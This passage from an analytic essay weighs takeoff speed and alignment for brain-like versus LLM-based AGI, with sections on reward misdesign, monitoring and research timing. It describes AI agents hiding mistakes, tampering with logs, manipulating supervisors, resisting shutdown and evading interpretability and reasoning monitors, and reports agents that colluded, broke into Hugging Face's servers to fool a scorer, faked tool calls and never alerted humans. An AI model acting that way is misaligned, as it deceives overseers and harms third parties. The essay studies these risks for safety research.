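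Whether a factor of 30 to 300 is a lot depends on the starting point. If Byrnes is right that a human-level system needs 2 × 10²² operations, 300 times that is 6 × 10²⁴. A thousand H100s could do that in under six months, and could do 30 times Byrnes's figure in less than three weeks. But Greenblatt suggests that the first version might be roughly 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. If a human lifetime takes 3 × 10²³ operations, as a reader in the same discussion estimates, that version would need 3 × 10²⁶, or 15 times GPT-4's total. Passing through the human range would then take between 450 and 4,500 times GPT-4's total. Only the largest companies could attempt that, and if training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, they would need between two and four years to get from the bottom of the human range to the top. The same evidence from Go therefore supports a sudden takeoff under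 Byrnes's assumption about computing power and a gradual one under Greenblatt's.

Byrnes offered his own Go analogy, in which LLMs correspond to the Go programs before AlphaGo and the new method corresponds to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that LLMs would then automate a large share of human work first, and a new method would overtake the best people within a year or two, using a vast amount of hardware. That is still fast, but a small team in a basement would not be taking an unprepared world by surprise.

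### How quickly researchers make algorithms efficient

In Greenblatt's account, the thousandfold inefficiency would keep the takeoff slow, so it matters how quickly developers could remove it. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, Byrnes argues that better algorithms produced less than half of the gains often credited to them, a three- or fourfold cut every year in the cost of training an LLM to a given standard. If a new method also had years of gains at that rate ahead of it, its first version would be far from its best.

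He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or by about 30% a year. Splitting a network into specialised parts, so that only some run at a time, accounts for a factor of two or three. Five other well-known changes together contribute a factor of less than 1.5, and he allows another factor of two for tricks that nobody has measured. The rest of the progress comes from better data, from fitting programs to particular chips, and from new abilities such as handling long texts, which are hard to count as efficiency.

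He checks this against nanochat, which matches GPT-2 (2019) on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the chips for 2.5, and better data for 8. These multiply to 600, close to the actual drop in cost, but he chose the numbers to fit.

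Byrnes says he has never trained an LLM, and readers with more experience objected to his estimate. One listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Byrnes's main source had not tested, and said that one of them, a training method, doubled efficiency by itself. Byrnes then raised his estimate from 3–5 to 10. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better data as part of software progress, so its figures are bound to be higher than his. The largest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at how quickly other developers match a level of ability that someone has already reached. It predicts that the computation required will fall by a factor of about 20 in the next year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. One commenter objected that a few unusually inefficient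 models accounted for most of the effect.

These rates lead to very different takeoffs if the first version is 1,000 times too inefficient. At 20-fold a year, developers would close the gap in a little over two years. At threefold a year they would need about six years, and at 30% about 26. Slow progress in the past therefore doesn't obviously favour Byrnes. It may mean that researchers found nearly everything there was to find, in which case a new method would also be close to its best soon after it appeared. But it may equally mean that improvements are hard to find, and his evidence can't distinguish between these explanations.

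Byrnes's better argument is that a brain-like algorithm, unlike an LLM, wouldn't depend on collections of human text, so developers wouldn't spend years improving those collections, and if training were cheap they could test ideas much faster. He also notes that early programs tend to be so crude that ordinary engineering can make them perhaps 20 times faster. Christiano, whose views on takeoff are usually the opposite of Byrnes's, guessed in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software tools and data of 2017, could nearly match that year's best machine learning in about three years. That is 60 person-years, not far above Byrnes's 30, although Christiano was talking about known kinds of learning and not about AGI.

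### How much warning to expect

Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree less about how long the warning period would last than their arguments suggest. Greenblatt explicitly claims that a powerful but inefficient system would come more than a year before a cheap superintelligence. Byrnes allows up to two years, so a delay of 18 months would fit both views. They disagree much more about whether anyone would notice the warning, because Greenblatt expects large training runs and AI that does valuable research, while Byrnes expects obscure papers and toy demonstrations.

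The warning would be as short as Byrnes fears only if the new method gains little from human text, runs on modest hardware from early on, and has no major flaw left by the time it becomes useful. Carlsmith's central estimate, which is also well below GPT-4's total, gives some support for modest hardware, but it concerns what is possible with the right software, not what a first attempt would need. Greenblatt's view requires only one of these three conditions to fail, so some period of visible progress is more likely than not. That period could still be very short if the flaw is one that a good team can fix in six months.

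Progress in LLMs also shortens the warning. Byrnes measures the warning from when the new method first does something LLMs can't, and that standard has risen a good deal since he wrote in June 2025. As LLMs improve, the new method must get closer to superintelligence before it meets that standard, so less time remains even if the method develops at the same pace.

Specialists could see it coming earlier. AlphaZero played badly for a while before it played well, and a system that learned from scratch would presumably pass through stages like those of an infant and a child. Byrnes mentions deaf children in Nicaragua who had no shared language and created a sign language with its own grammar. If a group of artificial agents did the same without any human language in their training, they would be worth nothing to a customer who already had an LLM, but they would be strong evidence that someone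 had found an important part of what LLMs lack. That evidence could appear well before Byrnes's two-year period begins.

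## How the alignment problem would differ, and which current work would carry over

If a brain-like method gave little warning, people would have to do much of the safety work before it arrived. Byrnes thinks most current alignment research would help less than people hope, because a brain-like AGI would get its motives from a different source. An LLM learns much of its behaviour from human text. When it apologises for a mistake or refuses to help with a burglary, it continues patterns from that text, which later training strengthened. A brain-like AGI would start without these patterns and learn to want whatever its programmers had written a reward for.

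A reward function may be only a few lines of code. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, published in December 2025, Byrnes imagines a program like AlphaZero learning Reversi with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Swapping the two numbers would make the program superhuman at losing, which is a different game with its own strategy. He says a 300-page RL textbook will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

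Researchers often get even modest reward functions wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to the reward functions in leading research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes how experts arrive at such functions. A reward that exactly matches the task often comes only with success, which makes learning slow, so experts substitute one that also rewards progress and adjust it by trial and error. They can correct the reward after watching a simulated car fail, but Byrnes worries about an AGI capable enough to hide the failure or prevent the correction.

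### From approval to manipulation

Suppose the programmers give an AGI reward whenever its supervisor approves of its work. This sounds reasonable, but it could go wrong as follows:

1. At first, the AGI gets approval mainly by doing good work, so its critic learns to score good work highly.
2. It makes a mistake that the supervisor doesn't notice, and gets the full reward anyway. The critic learns that hidden mistakes cost nothing.
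3. As the AGI's model of the world improves, it can predict what the supervisor will notice. It starts to find plans that nobody has ever rewarded, such as choosing projects whose faults will take years to appear.
4. The programmers add a penalty for lying. But they can apply it only to lies they detect, so in practice they are penalising the AGI for getting caught.
5. The AGI works out that it could secure approval permanently by controlling the supervisor, or whatever records the approval.

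Some invented numbers show why the penalty may not be enough. Say that admitting a mistake earns 2 points, hiding it earns 9 if nobody finds out, and discovery costs 10. If the chance of discovery is p, hiding earns on average

9(1 − p) − 10p = 9 − 19p.

That is more than 2 when p is below about 37%, so hiding is then the better option. If the penalty for discovery is 100 points instead, hiding is better only when p is below about 6%. The heavier penalty makes lying less attractive but gives the AGI more to gain from lowering p, for instance by tampering with the logs.

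The last step is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means. An agent can better achieve almost any goal if it stays switched on, has money and computing power, and stops people from changing that goal. Turner and colleagues proved a limited version of this in 2021, showing that in a broad class of simple environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which usually includes avoiding shutdown. The theorem applies to optimal agents, but training may produce one that is far from optimal.

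An agent may not come to want what its programmers reward. The critic learns from whatever thoughts were active when the reward came, so the AGI might end up valuing approval, honest work, or the sight of the supervisor smiling. Researchers call it inner misalignment when the learned goal differs from the reward, and outer misalignment when the reward fails to capture what the designers want. In the discussion under *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes notes that inner misalignment would remain a problem even if someone wrote the intended motivation perfectly in code.

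Inner misalignment could be beneficial if an AGI rewarded for approval came to value honesty for its own sake. Byrnes expects such benefits to be temporary because the critic keeps learning. Whenever the AGI loses a reward by being honest that it would have kept by lying, the critic's score for honesty falls a little.

### The "ruthless sociopath" argument

Byrnes made the general case in early 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, where ASI means artificial superintelligence. He predicts that, unless someone invents new techniques, a superintelligence will lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its ends, and won't care whether anyone lives or dies. His argument has four premises:

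1. An AI that can build companies or invent sciences must have some way of finding actions that work, since random actions would achieve nothing.
2. Only two ways are good enough in practice. The AI can imitate people, or it can search for actions that bring about the results it wants, which Byrnes calls consequentialism.
3. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so a superintelligence must rely on consequentialism.
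4. A search for the best way to reach a result will use any means available unless the designers prevent it, and nobody knows how to do that.

Byrnes's argument about the danger could hold even if he is wrong about the limits of LLMs. If LLMs stall before superintelligence, he expects researchers to reach it by another method that relies on consequentialism. If LLMs do reach it, he thinks it will be because someone has modified them to rely on consequentialism too.

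Readers objected most to the second premise. One suggested that LLMs could think at length and then train on their best conclusions, or work together inside elaborate software. Byrnes asked his critics to picture millions of LLMs sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years and told to invent as much as humanity has since 30,000 BC. There would have to be some way to choose which new ideas to keep. He argued that errors would build up if the LLMs kept whatever seemed right, and that if they kept what worked instead, the effect of human text would fade over the centuries until results had replaced it entirely.

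The sealed box is a severe test, because a system could transform the economy within five years while people kept supplying it with data and corrections. Choosing ideas by their results also doesn't have to make anyone ruthless. Mathematicians keep the proofs that work, and this has no obvious effect on how they treat their colleagues. Byrnes's argument also depends on the claim that this kind of learning would gradually overwrite an AI's scruples, and nobody has run an experiment long enough to test that.

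The fourth premise has better support, at least for simple systems. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to score more by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, so it never finished the race. But it had no concept of a race, whereas an AGI would understand what its designers meant. One commenter argued that a planner maximises a score over its own learned concepts, which could include loyalty or keeping promises, but admitted that a long search might find plans that scored high on loyalty without being loyal. However, an agent with this weakness would also choose plans for ordinary tasks that scored well but didn't work, so developers might have to fix the weakness to make the agent useful.

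### Why most people aren't ruthless

Many people are kind, which is a problem for this argument because, in Byrnes's own theory, the brain is a model-based RL system that pursues results. He gives the example of Alice, a retired nurse alone in a snowstorm with her dying daughter. Nobody will ever know what she does, but he expects more than 90% of people in her position to comfort the daughter.

He attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the human reward function. Human kindness is therefore evidence that a reward function leading to kindness probably exists, but not that programmers will arrive at one without trying. He doesn't consider even the first point proven, because kindness might also depend on growing up in a human body, among other people and at human speed, which would be impractical for an AGI.

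One critic thought Byrnes was making kindness too mysterious. People do better when others trust them, and friends and partners are good at detecting pretended care, so evolution favoured people who really cared. Developers could put AI under similar pressure, because they can see everything it does, look inside it, and have other capable AIs judge its conduct.

Byrnes replied with what he calls a strategy-stealing argument. Someone whose only drive is to have as many grandchildren as possible could notice and copy anything loving parents do that leads to more grandchildren, so they should have at least as many. He thinks evolution didn't produce such people because it had no way to write that goal into a brain, and because people are too poor at long-term planning to pursue it well. Neither limit would apply to a superintelligence, which could be honest when that served its goal and cheat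 when it was safe to. The critic answered that living a double life takes a lot of mental effort. Byrnes doubts this, because people can easily talk about a television character in one sentence and the actor in the next.

His reply is convincing for an AI far more capable than its judges. It is less convincing for early systems, which would sometimes misjudge whether anyone was watching and lose reward. Whether good habits formed at that stage would last is the same question as whether inner misalignment that happens to be beneficial can stay that way.

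He also argues that nothing like natural selection chooses an RL system's reward function, because programmers write it. That isn't quite true, since experts use trial and error, which is a kind of selection. But they select for behaviour they can see and like, so an agent that had learned to hide its faults would pass.

### Two plans for a safe brain-like AGI

Byrnes's series considers two kinds of safe brain-like AGI. One, a "controlled AGI", would have motives its designers chose, such as being helpful or wanting to design a better solar cell. The designers might teach it the concept of honesty from labelled examples, then reward it while it was thinking about honesty, so that it came to like the idea.

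Concepts like "helpful" become ambiguous in unusual cases. For example, if a religious believer worships a god who doesn't exist, whether it would be helpful to talk them out of it depends on which part of the meaning of "helpful" matters most. Byrnes has no good method for making an AGI settle such cases as people would want. Checking what the AGI has learned is also hard. He suggests imagining its knowledge as 10 million unlabelled items with a billion connections between them. A plan would be a list of a few thousand of these items, and someone would have to work out from the list whether the plan would kill 200 million people, while the AGI edited the connections several times a second.

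A "social-instinct AGI" would have drives modelled on the ones that make people care about each other, perhaps without envy or the desire for status. The plan's advantage is that these drives already work in people, at least some of the time. But people with normal instincts have done terrible things, and hardly any of them have had as much power as a superintelligence would. Its designers would also have much less control over what it ended up wanting.

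Byrnes has been trying to work out how these instincts function, and in 2025 he proposed two main drives. "Sympathy reward" makes it pleasant to think that someone we like is happy, and "approval reward" makes it pleasant to think that someone we admire would approve of us. Both respond to a person's own thoughts, so people can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody discovers. He contrasts this with what he calls "behaviourist" reward functions, which depend only on what an AI visibly does and so can't distinguish not lying from not getting caught. An AGI with something like approval reward could avoid this problem, but its programmers would need a reliable way to detect what it was thinking about, and the AGI might learn to think in ways the detector missed.

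The two drives are hypotheses, and Byrnes says they still need much more experimental evidence, particularly from maps of the brain's wiring. He has argued since 2022, in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, that nobody should expect a safety plan to appear by default, because building a powerful AGI doesn't require one.

Computer scientists have produced a few ideas about reward functions that could help. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do. Inverse reward design, the method behind *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), treats the reward that a programmer wrote as evidence about the reward they had in mind:

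P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) × P(w)

Here w̃ is the written reward and w is a possible true one. P(w̃ | w) is high if an agent following w̃ would do well, as judged by w, in the places the programmer had in mind. Suppose a programmer thinking only of grass and dirt writes a reward for reaching a target quickly, and the robot later comes to a field of lava. The programmer never considered lava, so w̃ fits a programmer who hates lava as well as one who doesn't mind it, and a cautious robot would go around. In the active version, the programmer also answers questions that narrow down the possible true rewards. This works when researchers can list the features that might matter, which they can do for a simple grid but not for human welfare.

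*The Reward Problem* argues that human designers hold RL back and that researchers should find other ways to produce rewards instead of writing reward functions by hand. Byrnes thinks this only moves the problem, because something would still have to determine which learned rewards were good.

His last post lists eight research programmes, one more than the original version in 2022, and rates each for priority:

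| Research programme | Priority out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Check the neuroscience in the series | 3 |
| Reverse-engineer human social instincts | 5 |
| Build a large, open model of the world that people can read | 3 |
| Build a secure and easy-to-use sandbox for AGIs | 3 |
| Design reward functions | 4 (5 if aimed at alignment) |
| Get an AGI to extend its concepts sensibly to unusual cases | 5 |
| Prove anything at all about what the items in a learned world model mean | 5 |
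| Combine the parts into a complete plan | 5 |

So far, the programme has produced a clearer description of the problem and some specific guesses about human instincts, but no reward function that makes an artificial agent care about people and no complete plan that Byrnes believes in. He thinks a solution probably exists and that he is making gradual progress, but says the right attitude for now is "pessimism and panic".

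### Which work on language models would carry over

Current methods might fail on a brain-like AGI because it might not have learned by imitating people, it would be trying to maximise an explicit reward, and its weights would keep changing. Nobody has such a system to test, so the entries below are judgements.

| Type of work | No human text to imitate | An explicit reward | Changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
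| Character training | Mostly fails | Reward may override character | Needs constant renewal |
| Interpretability | Works, though concepts may be unfamiliar | Works if nobody trains against it | Needs constant renewal |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Fails unless the AGI reasons in words | Works if reward ignores the reasoning | Reasoning may become unreadable |
| Oversight by weaker judges | Partly works | Judges become a target | Gap in ability may widen |
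| Behavioural evaluation | Works | Works until the AGI recognises tests | Results go out of date |

Character training depends most on imitation. Developers describe the character they want, often in a document they call a constitution, and train the model on answers that fit it. In 2025, Maiya and colleagues gave small open models 11 characters this way. These characters held up better against hostile prompts than ones produced by instructions alone. The method works because the model has already learned from human text how, for example, an honest person talks. Byrnes argues that if everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" then told a lie, training a model on a constitution that promised honesty would produce a model that lies.

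A reader proposed repeating the character training while an AI went on learning. Byrnes answered that as the AI's weights drifted further from human text, there would be less reason to expect the constitution's words to produce the matching behaviour. Developers could use a separate judge with fixed weights, but an AI under strong pressure to please the judge would find ways to fool it, and weak pressure might not stop the drift. Nobody has tested any of this over years of learning.

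Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, has the best chance of carrying over. Some evidence comes from AlphaZero, which never imitated people. Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from it that seemed to go beyond human knowledge, and four grandmasters who studied examples got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. The methods can also reveal motives in LLMs. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. A brain-like AGI might be easier to examine in one respect, because it would have a separate critic whose score for a given plan researchers could read.

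Byrnes doubts that interpretability would be enough. He expects that it would find the AGI scheming, that retraining from scratch would give the same result, and that using the finding as a training signal would teach the AGI to hide its thoughts. Bailey and colleagues showed a related weakness in 2024 by finding inputs that made LLMs behave harmfully while their internal activity looked harmless to the monitors. Interpretability would still be valuable, because clear evidence of scheming could persuade a company to stop.

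Monitoring written reasoning works well on some LLMs. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitor given a model's reasoning caught 95% of its attempts to cheat on coding tasks, compared with 60% for one given only its actions. When they penalised the model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A brain-like AGI would not need to think in English. Its designers could make it write down its plans, but it would be writing them for its supervisors, and they could differ from its actual thoughts.

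Research on oversight by weaker judges should remain relevant, because the difficulty of judging a more capable system has little to do with whether that system learned by imitation. The results so far are not encouraging. In 2025, Engels and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. With a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess means the stronger player scores about 91%, the overseer won about 52% of the time in debates but only about 10% when looking for hidden flaws in code. With a brain-like AGI, the judge's verdict might be the reward itself, so the AGI would search directly for ways to mislead the judge.

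Behavioural tests can be run on any system, but they are useful only if the system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the o3 model to avoid covert rule-breaking, reducing the rate in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested, which accounted for some of the improvement. If an AGI kept learning after a test, even an accurate result would apply only to the version tested.

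### Whether the two problems will merge

The strongest objection to treating these as separate problems is that each generation of LLMs is trained with more RL. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argued that pretraining gives a model many possible ways to behave and RL selects among them. The reward can already be complicated, since one LLM may score another's answers against a long constitution. The commenter pointed out that hardly anyone studies how different rewards would change an LLM's motives, the same question Byrnes wants people to study for brain-like AGI. If the commenter is right, Byrnes's research is useful now, and the labs' experience with RL will also be useful for brain-like AGI.

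A 2025 experiment at Anthropic partly supports this view. MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on the kinds of coding tasks the company uses in training. The model then behaved badly in other situations, and in one test it tried to sabotage safety research 12% of the time. As Byrnes would expect, RL had produced bad motives by rewarding the wrong thing. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but did much less harm elsewhere. However, this remedy worked by changing what cheating meant to the model, which had learned that meaning from human text, so it might not work at all on a system that hadn't learned from people.

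Another reader, more optimistic about a merger, thought it more than 50% likely that LLM-based AGI would pursue goals effectively and still keep a decent character, as good scientists and entrepreneurs do. Byrnes has described what would make him doubt his own view. He would "definitely" be confused if a company trained a model with RLVR alone, without pretraining, and it wasn't ruthless. He would "probably" be confused if a model still behaved well after so much RL that its reasoning no longer resembled any language. The laboratories may approach the second case by continuing their current work.

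### The Hugging Face attack

Both sides have to explain why OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed the break-in from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

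OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the exercises were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but on 8 July one of them, stuck on an impossible task, started leaving messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, so they began looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

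On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face passwords on the internet. The next day, hundreds of agents joined an attack on the company, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. An automated analysis of 100 agents who joined at the busiest time found that 97 were looking for information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Contrary to what they had assumed, OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, so they could have had a perfect score by submitting the flags they had already calculated.

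This closely resembles the difference between penalising lies and penalising getting caught. The agents expected a penalty for cheating, so many tried to make their cheating look legitimate. Agents successfully faked tool calls in at least 7% of the transcripts, although the investigators found only small tests. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The investigators found three to six agents who considered alerting a human, and none who did.

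However, the agents don't fit the description of a ruthless sociopath very well. Some gave up their own chance of success so that others could learn from the result. One refused to take part in the attack after recognising it as malicious. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to data, and dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be manipulative. The agents often tried to get past automated security checks, but the investigators found very little reasoning about deceiving people. Loyalty to the group and indifference to outsiders are a common human failing, so the agents may have picked this up from human text. It may also have come from RL, since OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some situations.

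The investigation also provides evidence about two methods for overseeing AI: reading its reasoning and using AI to analyse its behaviour. The agents' messages to each other showed that they aimed to fool the scorer, and their written reasoning also showed that many recognised the attack was outside their task. But people read this reasoning only after the attack, and they could read it because the agents were LLMs. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They found that it made errors, tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and might have misled them without their noticing.

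Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The attack is strong evidence that capable LLM agents will knowingly harm a third party to do better on a test, which makes it harder to argue that a human-like base is enough to keep them safe. It doesn't show whether RL had weakened their scruples, because the investigators had agreed not to examine how training produced the behaviour, and OpenAI removed some details about the research model's training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to establish whether particular RL runs reinforced such behaviour. OpenAI has said that its agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May. If they earned reward for what they did there, this would be a case of the reward-function problem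 in an LLM, but so far only OpenAI can find out whether they did.

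## Which alignment research is urgent when the kind and date of AGI are unknown

A researcher choosing a project in 2026 doesn't know whether the first AGI will be an LLM or something brain-like, or whether it will arrive in three years or thirty. Only part of the work that would help with one kind would also help with the other. The researcher could wait to find out which kind is coming, but the more urgent the research is, the more harm the delay would do.

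Research is urgent to the extent that starting it a year later would do harm. Urgency differs from importance, which is how much good a solution would do, and from neglect, which is how few people are looking for one. A constitution for a city on Mars may be important and is certainly neglected, but waiting until 2040 to start on it would do little harm.

How much a year's delay costs depends on the type of work. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten, each doubling of the total effort adds roughly the same amount to the chance of solving it. In other words, the chance grows with the logarithm of the effort. If a team of fixed size has T years left and starts a year late, the logarithm falls by

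ln(T / (T − 1)),

which is 0.22 when T is 5 and 0.04 when T is 25. A year's delay therefore costs about five and a half times as much when AGI is five years away as when it is 25 years away.

Some research can't go faster with more people because each step depends on the one before. If such a project takes eight years, starting now instead of next year matters only if AGI arrives between eight and nine years from now. Otherwise, both starts would finish in time or both would finish too late. If AGI were equally likely to arrive at any time from 5 to 25 years from now, the chance that starting now matters would be 5%. The chance would be the same for a 15-year project. It would be zero for a three-year project, which could safely wait a year, and for a 30-year project, which would already be too late.

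### What the literature on timing recommends

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) sets out the main reasons for working early or late on dangers that could end humanity. Ord's reason for waiting, which he calls nearsightedness, is that people see distant dangers poorly, so someone who spends ten years on one may find that it was the wrong danger or that others would have dealt with it anyway.

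Several kinds of work are better done early. Changing direction and learning lasting skills are worth more the sooner they happen. So is recruiting, and Ord thought an hour of it could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Research may also need an early start because some steps can't begin until others are finished. Ord called this "serial depth" and was less certain of it than of anything else on his list, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

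He guessed that research on a specific danger might be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while recruiting or finding a better direction might be worth ten times as much now. He therefore recommended putting off most of the specific research for a decade or so. But he was relying on a survey of experts whose median dates for human-level AI were 25 to 35 years away. Nearsightedness is now a much weaker reason to delay work on LLMs, because researchers can experiment on them, but it remains a strong reason to delay work on brain-like AGI, which nobody can examine yet.

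A year later, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked how to divide effort between AI that comes soon, within 20 years, and AI that comes 20 to 70 years from now. In his model, the value of a little extra work on either problem is

v = p × n ÷ r,

where p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is all the work that people will do on it before they need the answer. Dividing by r follows from the logarithm, because one more person adds less to a large total than to a small one.

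He collected guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and used the medians. They thought AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem, and that the later problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so by these estimates work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on later AI.

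That result assumes that today's work has no effect on how many people join later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, in which the work on each problem grows exponentially and extra work now raises all later work by the same percentage. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done. The median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on later AI about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. The guesses also varied so much (from 1.4 to 30 for the ratio of total work) that using a different colleague's numbers could reverse the answer.

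His "soon" period runs until 2035, which covers most forecasts of LLM-based AGI and the early part of Byrnes's range for brain-like AGI. Dates alone therefore separate the two problems less clearly than in his example, but the same formula works for two kinds of AGI.

### The case for putting LLMs first

If LLMs become AGI in 2029, people already in the field will do nearly all the work of making them safe, because a student who starts a doctorate now would finish too late. Cotton-Barratt argued more generally that only people working today can address dangers that come early, while many others will have time to work on later ones.

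This argument supports preparing for early AGI of any kind. Byrnes's range for brain-like AGI starts in about 2030. If it arrived then, only today's researchers would be available to prepare for it too, and far fewer of them work on brain-like AGI than on LLMs. The argument still favours work on LLMs, because most people who expect AGI that soon expect it to come from LLMs, but it doesn't justify ignoring brain-like AGI.

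Advocates of LLM work also expect people to be better prepared for brain-like AGI later. If it is 15 years away, the alignment field could grow tenfold, neuroscientists could map more of the brain's wiring, and someone might build a small brain-like system to experiment on. Much of what people write about brain-like AGI today would then be guesswork that later researchers would have to redo.

But growth in AI safety doesn't guarantee growth in this part of it. Most newcomers have gone to LLMs, where they can run experiments and companies will pay them. Expected resources can also disappear. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argued that funders should probably be spending more now, and named the FTX Foundation as one of the philanthropic organisations playing a crucial role. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, collapsed in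 November 2022.

A third argument is that earlier work on brain-like AGI may be wasted if LLMs become AGI first. An aligned AGI could work out how to align its successors or help governments stop people from building dangerous ones, while a misaligned AGI might kill everyone.

Byrnes rejects the premise because he doesn't think LLMs will get that far. Even if they do, the conclusion follows only if the first AGI, or whoever controls it, can decide what anyone builds afterwards. LLMs that automated AI research without gaining that control might invent a brain-like algorithm within a year or two, and people would have to deal with it using whatever research already existed. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes calls the world before that point "a lesser problem" that most alignment researchers are already working on, and wishes them luck. The Hugging Face attack has since made it harder to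 assume that others are handling the problem of LLM agents adequately.

### The case for starting on brain-like AGI now

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He puts nearly everyone at the leading laboratories, the main funders and the government AI institutes in this group. He says many of them agree that AI methods might change when asked directly, but answer every other question as if they won't.

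He also opened the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers post their work, and scrolled through 20 posts before finding one that wasn't about LLMs or premised on them. This is a small sample, and even if 10% of all posts were about something else, he would have a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of seeing 20 in a row about LLMs.

Byrnes gives another estimate in the last post of his series, *Conclusion*, which he revised in January 2026. A tally that runs to 2024 put worldwide funding for AGI safety at about $150 million a year, including the companies' safety teams. Byrnes guesses that technical alignment research unrelated to LLMs gets well under 1% of that. Even 1% would be $1.5 million, enough for ten researchers at $150,000 each, and not all of them would be working on brain-like AGI. He warns that the total depends on what one counts as safety research, since some people would include everything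 Anthropic spends. Both estimates are his guesses, and a count of researchers by topic would be better evidence.

Neglect doesn't make the work urgent, since a field can be small because its members can't usefully do much yet. Some research on LLMs, particularly interpretability, would also help with brain-like AGI, so the field isn't as unprepared as the 95% suggests. Byrnes thinks, as he explains in *Foom & Doom 2*, that LLMs are easy to make helpful and honest only because they learned by imitation, so he expects much less of the other LLM research to carry over.

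Byrnes's own programme seems to require steps that must be done in order. Someone has to identify the drives that make people care about each other, write them as a reward function, test that function in learning agents, and then fit it into a complete plan with a training environment and a sandbox. Byrnes started with the question of human social instincts in 2022 and took until 2025 to propose two drives, which are still hypotheses. At that pace, the remaining steps could easily take another ten years.

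But that is mostly the pace of one researcher. Twenty people might test several hypotheses at once, and Ord's doubts about serial depth apply here too. A long sequence also makes nearsightedness worse, because an error in the first step ruins all the later ones. Byrnes says that if his account of the brain is wrong, people should throw out the whole series. Checking it early would therefore take little effort and avoid years of wasted work. He gives this only 3 points out of 5, with one point off because of his "utterly-unjustifiable overconfidence" that he is right, so anyone less confident should give it 4.

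Byrnes also argues that agreement takes time. Good safety research is useless if the people who build AGI ignore it, and people who have spent their careers on a design won't drop it as soon as someone publishes a sound argument that it is dangerous. The theories of evolution and plate tectonics took decades to gain general acceptance.

Opinion can change much faster once people can see a working system, as it did after ChatGPT. A working brain-like system would probably persuade more people in a month than ten years of essays about a hypothetical one. Starting early may therefore win less agreement than Byrnes hopes, although it would give people something to agree on once such a system existed.

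All of these arguments depend on how much warning there is before superintelligence. If brain-like AGI goes from obscurity to superintelligence in under two years, as Byrnes expects, there won't be time to recruit researchers and complete several stages of research. He therefore wants alignment methods and tests ready while the new kind of AI is good only for toy demonstrations, or even earlier. If weaker versions come first and do valuable work for a year or more, as Greenblatt expects, LLM researchers could switch to them and learn more from a real system than anyone can from theory. Byrnes's case for starting early is much stronger for an eight-year project than for one that a large team could finish in a year.

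### A worked example

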